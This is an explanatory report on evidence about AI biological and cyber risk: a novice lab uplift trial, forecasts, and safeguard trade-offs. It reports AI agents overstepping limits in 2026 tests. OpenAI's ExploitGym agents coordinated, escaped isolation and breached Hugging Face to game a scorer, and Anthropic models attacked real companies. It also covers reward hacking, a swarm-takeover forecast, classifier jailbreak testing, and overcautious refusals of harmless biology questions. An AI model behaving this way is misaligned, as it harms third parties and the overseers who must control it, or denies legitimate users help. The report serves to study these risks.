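The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial, with funding from Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

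For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that imitated parts of producing a virus. They could try each task as often as they liked, but nobody taught them how, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off, so the classifiers cannot explain the result.

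The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with access to AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

So few participants succeeded that two more successes in the group with models would have raised its rate to 7.8% and put it ahead. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter and with models more than doubling them. Since 6.6% succeeded without models, the interval corresponds to a success rate with models of between just under 2% and about 17%.

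The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer succeeded, so Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The result does rule out very large effects. If models had enabled 40% of novices to finish, about 31 of the 77 would have done so. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect. That seems right for the average participant, the models of the time and the tasks in the trial.

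Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which uses more of the data than counting the nine people who finished. They estimated that AI models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers devised it after seeing how few people had finished. It makes a modest benefit more likely than none, but it does not rule out no effect or a slight handicap.

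Other results also favored the group with models. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people had to complete the earlier stages to reach the later ones. Still, it suggests that models helped people get started and get further, even when they did not finish.

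The participants were not very impressed with the models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less convinced that the models were useful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Joe Torres, a senior author, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times.

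### Why the result may not hold for newer models

A reanalysis of the trial suggests that those wrong answers caused much of the failure. One core task began with choosing components, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 participants with models who requested materials as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 then completed the task, so poor manual skill seemed to be the obstacle.

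Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked the participants' notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. Many participants had requested the right components along with several wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four others combined the right components incorrectly. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did. That is a success rate of 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. The 29 may have been more able than the others, who might not have matched that rate even with better advice. But choosing the wrong components is an error of knowledge, which better models can correct.

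Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial might therefore show more uplift. It might also show that better advice gets novices more quickly to a manual step they can't perform. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best available experiment tested models that are now more than a year old.

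Part of the difficulty is that a careful trial takes much longer than the days or weeks companies often have between finishing a model and releasing it. METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial, notes that developers launched four new frontier models during it. Righetti proposes running a careful trial perhaps every six months, alongside quicker tests of each new model.

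Money is a minor obstacle to running such trials. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than a hundredth of what it costs to develop a leading model. It also took four people more than a year, and METR thinks the scarce resource is people who can run these trials well. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab may help. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

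A larger trial of the same design would still not cover trained attackers. Expert teams are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the aim is something new. METR considers studies of experts feasible and wants work on them to start now. There is currently much less public evidence on experts than on beginners.

### Anthropic's two levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates help with known weapons from help with new ones. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, says this level covers weapons that people have developed before. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which could do more damage if existing defences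 did not work against them.

Anthropic has reworded the second level. The earlier version referred to assistance for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new level looks harder to reach, because a model can help a team considerably without replacing its best scientist.

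The wording matters because recent models may be close to the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That finding would be hard to reconcile with the older wording, and it fits the newer one only because helping specialists is different from replacing them.

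A month later, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. It reasoned that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and so gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the verdict on Opus 5 depend on the earlier, less certain verdict on Mythos 5.

MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that Anthropic had used both human-run and automated tests for CB-2. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test dated from May. Tests can become too easy within months. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, became too easy to show that models lagged behind experts.

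Anthropic treats its models as capable of CB-1 help, although the only large laboratory trial found no significant uplift. Participants in that trial had access to Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic first adopted ASL-3 protection. The company said only that it could not rule out uplift from Opus 4, not that it had demonstrated any. Such a classification is a reason to add safeguards before uplift is proven, but it is poor evidence that an attack is likely.

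CB-2 also raises the question of who would be responsible for a novel weapon, because scientists can design biological material with small specialised models that frontier developers may have had no part in making. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. A general-purpose model could still increase the danger by operating these tools for someone who lacked the training. NTI's *Risky Business* describes agents that combine a language model with specialised biological software and, potentially, laboratory robots.

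### Hands-on skill, and the person who gets lucky

The most persuasive reason to doubt that chatbots will produce bioterrorists is that laboratory work is a craft. Olvera compares it to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching a practitioner and failing many times under supervision. Even accurately moving a small amount of liquid depends on the angle and speed of the hand, and some materials are so fragile that a tremor can ruin them. Written instructions leave out much of this because experienced people no longer notice that they know it.

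The usual reply is that a model can coach as well as instruct. It can answer questions when something goes wrong, look at a photograph and suggest what to try next. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the Virology Capabilities Test, told TIME that almost anyone now has access to a virology expert that does not judge them. The laboratory trial only modestly supports this reply, because 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, and those who used the models more did not do better at keeping cells alive. If coaching was the models' main advantage, many novices did not know how to use it, though some may learn.

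The trial also weakened the objection. More than half of the people with no model and no teacher managed to keep cells alive, which specialists had expected to be difficult for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. At least some supposedly unwritten knowledge is therefore available from videos and practice. The objection still has force, because the remaining tasks were much harder.

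Automation could further weaken the barrier that a lack of laboratory skill poses to attackers. NTI finds that laboratories which customers operate remotely are making experiments easier to run and removing the need for years of hands-on training. An attacker using one would have to get dangerous work past the people who run it, and the owners can make that harder.

Even if the hands-on work defeats nearly everyone who tries, someone may succeed if enough people try. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted by Transformer, Dario Amodei worries that there may be many malicious people of average ability, and that if killing millions becomes easy, "sooner or later one of them will do it". If 1,000 people tried, each with a one-in-10,000 chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 10%. If models doubled each person's chance, it would be about 18%. A trial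 with 153 participants could not detect a doubling of such a small individual chance.

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption about how many people would try. With ten attempts instead of 1,000, the same doubling raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%. Manheim observes that most people have no wish to commit terrorism, which suggests a low number, but past attempts are a poor guide if difficulty discouraged people from trying. Better laboratory trials would not settle how many people would want to try, because they measure only what people can do.

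### What forecasters expect

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for its 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several hypothetical abilities. One of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which models now appear to have done.

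The increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, since such an epidemic would kill 100,000 people or more. This large expected harm comes from a small probability that depends entirely on the experts' judgment. The survey also covered scenarios with mitigations in place, so 1.5% is not a prediction of what will happen if governments and companies respond.

The laboratory trial was a rare chance to check such judgments. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict its result. They included virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without models and 27% with them. The virologists overestimated most, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters came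 closest, at 8% and 16%.

This is a reason to be wary of expert alarm about what novices can do, especially the virologists' estimates. But people can also underestimate models. Parry and colleagues note that models' test scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

The respondents also estimated the risk that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. These figures include accidental laboratory releases, so they don't isolate the risk of terrorism or AI's contribution to it.

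Parry and colleagues also asked how a different result would change the estimates. If a future trial found that 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks and only 5% of the others did, the median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold difference in success rates would roughly double the estimated risk of a disaster. The smaller increase makes sense if other steps still stop most attackers and part of the risk comes from accidents and from people who need no help. The respondents did not expect such a result soon. They predicted that 7% of the people with models would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models.

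## Harm from the developers' own systems

Cyberattacks and biological attacks normally start with someone who wants to do harm, but in 2026 AI models broke into the computers of several real organisations without anyone asking them to. Their developers, or outside testers working with the developers, were running the models at the time. These incidents are a large part of why critics describe developers, and not only users, as dangerous.

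The systems involved were agents, meaning models that can use programs and other tools to work through long tasks on their own. In the best-documented cases, they were taking cybersecurity tests, in which an agent must break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden data. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests so that refusals don't hide a model's abilities. This is a reasonable way to measure a hazard, but it leaves little besides the test's isolation to protect the outside world.

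### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious case involved a test called ExploitGym. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, each meant to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from an internal research model that the company never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

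ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those were impossible because the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit could not be exploited. The agents rarely gave up. Some agents found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but might produce information for the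 group.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had found the data by the intended route. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, but the agents began looking for ways to fool the one they expected. They attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and datasets, because it might hold records showing how the scorer worked.

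About 700 agents joined the attack, which began on 11 July. They were a small fraction of all the agents OpenAI had launched, but more than 90% of the 533 already active on the board took part. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent stopped over this concern, then continued after another posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

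The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The agents also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Between 13 and 19 July, they gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

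### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. According to its technical report, an agent first messaged other agents on 12 May, during training. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared service. OpenAI repaired it and tightened access, but the leaders handling the problem did not understand what the messages meant, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to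 some early signals.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and made it public on 16 July, without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI's own alert, on 19 July, concerned its internal systems. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes. The disclosure came ten days after the attack began and about eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents misbehaving.

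OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

The independent inquiry can confirm only part of this history. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say they flagged any important removals. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have AI models help analyse the records, and they warn that these models were often unreliable. They did not investigate the earlier incidents in training or the quality of OpenAI's response. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone, though it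 is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company.

### Other incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed breaches at three organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident. All four happened in tests built by the security company Irregular. The last row of the table covers a separate test by the UK's AISI.

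| Model | What it did | Discovery and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic found the incident in August and disclosed it in September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company whose name matched that of a fictional target; took credentials and user data and deleted records | Anthropic found the incident on 24 July and disclosed it on 30 July |
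| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Anthropic found the incident on 24 July and disclosed it on 30 July |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real | Anthropic found the incident on 24 July and disclosed it on 30 July |
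| Claude Mythos 5, in AISI's test | Took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet | AISI reported the incident on 4 August |

Anthropic published the first three cases within a week of finding them, but took much longer to find them. The earliest of the three dated from April, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed anything either. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

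### A badly run test or a badly behaved model

Anthropic first argued that its July cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A model that believed it was in a simulation would have had no reason to spare the systems it found. On this reading, Anthropic and Irregular are to blame for failing to check the connection, and the remedy is to check it in future.

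The more troubling reading is that the models noticed signs that they were attacking real people's computers and disregarded them. If so, the fault lies in how Anthropic trained them, and it could reappear wherever anyone uses them. Sealing off the test would have prevented the damage but not fixed the fault. Anthropic is responsible on either reading, since it both trained the models and arranged the test. The readings differ on how much more trouble to expect and whether customers are exposed to it.

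Anthropic also gave Congress the milder account of the incidents, in a 24 August reply to questions from Representative Greg Casar. thezvi reproduces a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

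Anthropic began to back away from its earlier claims within days. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and the models' behaviour. In September, Anthropic went further and said it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed.

Anthropic had by then run experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from particular points in the recorded attack and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the history of the task, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had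 interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

The same method weakened a reassuring point emphasised in the July account, that the most recent of the three models had stopped on its own. When researchers reran that model from points during its attack, it usually kept going. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better, attacking much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

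AISI's incident is further evidence that misconfiguration does not explain every incident. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the model's unauthorised actions online did not depend on a connection left open by mistake.

OpenAI's case is even harder to blame on a bad setup, because its agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get out, and OpenAI itself calls their behaviour misaligned. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, was more forgiving, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). He may well be right, but a system pursuing a test score can do serious damage even if damage isn't its goal.

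The test setup still mattered. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The impossible tasks also gave agents a reason to look outside the exercise. The best-supported explanation is that careless testing exposed a fault left by training.

Anthropic has some evidence of where such faults come from. It deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Before this training, it had not misbehaved to the same degree. The simulations can't show that flawed training tasks caused the real incidents, but they make that explanation plausible. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than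 it could check them. When it froze changes for about a month, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use.

### Why keeping a model private is not enough

Keeping a dangerous model off the market doesn't prevent harm it causes while still inside the company. OpenAI never planned to sell the model most responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, and agents had first reached the internet without permission while OpenAI was still training its models.

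A model can be less restrained inside the company than outside it. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents, but the models under test ran without them. An internal model may also be closer to valuable systems, as it was when the agents took over OpenAI's research cluster. A publicly released model is better protected, but millions of people can use it, including some who want to misuse it.

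Someone could also steal a private model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's monitoring, as anyone can with an open-weight model, but the public might not know that the thief had it. Anthropic considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and responded by reducing the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. Its security planning now also covers the possibility that its own models will hack their way out or that attackers will use AI to break in. Anthropic does not claim that a theft has occurred. A thief would gain most from a model far ahead of anything already available, which is also the kind that a cautious company would be most inclined to withhold.

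A model that a developer uses only internally can also do lasting damage through its work. Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. If a model with a tendency to cheat writes training tasks or checks other models' results, its successor could learn to cheat too, even if neither model ever leaves the company. No published incident shows this happening. It is still a serious concern because people would have to find the fault in work they had delegated to save time.

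### Amodei's forecast

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a swarm as misaligned as the one at OpenAI, but more capable, could have caused a catastrophe. Writing in September 2026, he worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

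OpenAI had already called the intrusion a "warning shot" and predicted that other companies' models, including open ones, would soon be similarly capable. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Amodei's warning alongside Anthropic's prospectus, which describes, in more general terms, systems that could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. Neither OpenAI's statement nor the prospectus includes a second estimate of when a swarm could seize the internet.

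AISI's Zero Energy results support the part of the forecast about capability, but no defenders responded in that test, as they would to an attack on the whole internet. The July swarm also depended on its developer. It ran on OpenAI's computers, and its activity fell sharply once many of the runs had ended. Its members sometimes interfered with one another. To outlast an attempt to switch it off, a swarm would need computing power elsewhere or would have to leave behind malicious software that works without the swarm. Leaving software behind is easier, because criminals already run botnets without frontier models.

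Amodei described what a swarm might be capable of but gave no probability that it would happen. He also used the forecast to argue for pacing. The forecast deserves attention because he sees unreleased models, but the published evidence does not establish his timetable.

### Small losses, disclosed by the companies

One objection to this alarm is that the developers' own systems have done very little damage. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic cost was minimal. Misuse has caused greater losses so far. Attackers using ARTEX have breached far more organisations than the developers' own systems are known to have breached.

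The companies also deserve some credit for what the public knows. Anthropic searched for incidents that the victims had not noticed. It later extended the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious as the four. OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand of its agents' records and published findings that damaged its reputation.

But incidents seem to have been rare in good part because the models seldom had the chance to cause harm, so the low total is a poor guide to how they behave when they do. The July cases came from six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and most of the others may never have offered a real target. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The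 rates might be different on real systems.

The losses stayed small because the OpenAI agents were looking for information about a test and most of what they could reach was useless for that, not because someone was in control. Agents with the same access and a different task might have deleted data or shut services down.

Voluntary disclosure also has limits. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's announcement, and that nothing in its reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. He had asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, but the company did not answer, and outsiders cannot work out the number. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. A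 complete log could support the companies' case if it showed that incidents were becoming rarer while agents did more of the work.

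## How far safeguards reduce the danger

Safeguards can prevent serious harm when a company leaves them on. The classifiers missing from Anthropic's tests would have done so. Developers use several kinds of safeguards together because one may catch what another misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* describes OpenAI's December 2025 plan, which combined training, detection systems, access controls, monitoring and testing by outside specialists.

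### What each layer does

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can do so without other software, but its only information about users is what they tell it. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask it the same question. Further training can also undo these refusals, so they offer little protection once anyone can alter the weights.

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and may pass a blocked request to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage design. A probe that uses little compute reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The design adds only about 1% to the compute used.

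*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking this design. Nobody found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight dangerous test questions. The result is encouraging, although the researchers all work at Anthropic and a real attacker might not need all eight answers. Outside testers still find failures in the safeguards of the major chatbots, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*.

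A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a dangerous project made up of ordinary-looking requests. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, and the developer can then ban the user. Anthropic relied on such a pattern, sensitive work combined with attempts to conceal it, when it blocked the scientists whose work it thought could support weapons development. One had wanted help with a grant proposal to modify a virus, which can be legitimate research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic never established what the scientists intended. Monitoring may also come too late, because a user can get the answer before the company closes the account.

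Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return, but they do not reveal what a person wants. They also do not stop an intruder who has taken over a genuine customer's account. With trusted access, the developer also considers what someone needs the model for. The danger then comes from the vetted organisations, any of which might employ a dishonest person or suffer a break-in.

These safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights. Anthropic has limited how many staff can access the weights, which reduces the risk of theft, but some people and machines must still handle them for the model to run.

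Layers of safeguards tend to miss the same attacks, because a harmful request that the model fails to flag will often get past the classifier too. If three layers each missed one attack in ten and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. The overlap lets more through, and nobody outside the companies has the data to estimate how many.

### Why small error rates block so many people

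Suppose a million people a day ask a chatbot about biology, and ten of them want to make a weapon. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else would block about 10,000 students, doctors and researchers a day, or more than 1,100 for each attacker it stops. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would still block more than 100 innocent people for each attacker.

This may be justified. If each refusal wastes ten minutes, 10,000 of them waste nearly 1,700 hours, or about one person's working year. If each of the nine attackers had a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100,000 people, stopping them would prevent almost one expected death a day. With a one-in-a-billion chance, it would prevent less than a thousandth of a death, and the same refusals would look wasteful. So people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how strict a classifier should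 be, even if they agree on how often it makes mistakes.

Anthropic reports that its first classifiers of this type refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and that the newer design flagged 0.05% in a trial on live traffic, a fall from 3,800 to 500 per million requests. But specialists are wrongly flagged much more often than the average user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26.05% of those in a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the errors are partly due to the classifiers' limited ability and may become less common.

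When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately accepted more false alarms from its safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that it expected to frustrate legitimate biologists but thought misuse could be catastrophic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of a broad set of tasks to an older model. These rates come from test questions, so they don't measure how often ordinary users get refusals.

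### The people who were refused

Some of the blocked questions were harmless. In July 2026, users complained that Fable 5 would not explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). Digital Trends reports a more serious case, in which Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI's executives have reportedly been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers.

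In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models how a soap-like compound breaks open human cells in patient samples, a routine laboratory question. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick graded their reports between 60% and 85%, compared with 75% for the earlier Opus 5. DeepSeek's best answer cost five cents. One question graded by one person is weak evidence of which model is best, but the refusal did not keep the information from anyone who could download an open-weight model.

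Security researchers also complain that a developer may weaken a model without telling them. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that an outright block is at least transparent, whereas hidden restrictions leave researchers unable to tell why a model has stopped working. Their company, Hacktron, sells security testing and needs models that will do this work.

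Anthropic tried a hidden safeguard on machine-learning work and dropped it after protests. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, the company admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff" but warned that visible safeguards are easier to evade and so must cover more requests. Letting users know when a safeguard has acted may therefore mean more false alarms, at least for a while.

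### Would attackers get the same help elsewhere?

The worked example assumed that a blocked attacker gives up. People who make the marginal-risk argument expect the attacker to use another model instead. On this view, a company achieves little by restricting its model if an equally capable one is already free to download, and only delays attackers by six months if one will be free by then.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The figure comes from an index that combines many kinds of test, so it is a poor guide to any particular danger.

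In July, AISI tested the hacking ability of two leading Chinese models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on short tasks Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In a longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The overall lag was four to seven months, down from the six to ten that AISI had measured for most of 2025.

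The gap between open and closed models has not clearly kept shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tests, which puts it at about their level in early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. The real gap may be wider, since *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate it by almost half. According to the same analysis, though, the outside services used to run open models may make them look worse than they are.

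The lag also varies with the task. In July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude at spotting one common kind of flaw, but that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model started from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

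A test by Vals AI in November suggests that some restricted models have only a fairly small lead over models anyone can download. In simulated company networks, a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of its objectives and a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026). The difference was larger in the harder of the two networks, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. But an attempt with DeepSeek's model cost $2 to $3 and one with OpenAI's cost $17 to $46, so an attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek's for the price of one with OpenAI's.

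### What a few months buys

The best evidence on the value of a delay comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a small group of large American companies early access to Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The companies could use it to find flaws in their own and open-source software, while the public had no access. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 of these companies with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese companies, and took no longer than before to fix them.

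Attackers did not seem to benefit from the extra disclosures. The share of flaws that they exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese companies, but Mosk found no change in the number exploited. The share fell because the companies disclosed more flaws. This is good evidence that the programme did no harm, but weaker evidence that it prevented attacks.

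The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Anthropic chose the companies, and Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules. The increase in disclosures was only about 40% relative to 26 large companies outside China, according to a summary carried by Mediafax. Mosk also could not see whether users had installed the fixes. A six-month head start helps Microsoft or Google much more than it helps a hospital that won't update its machines this year.

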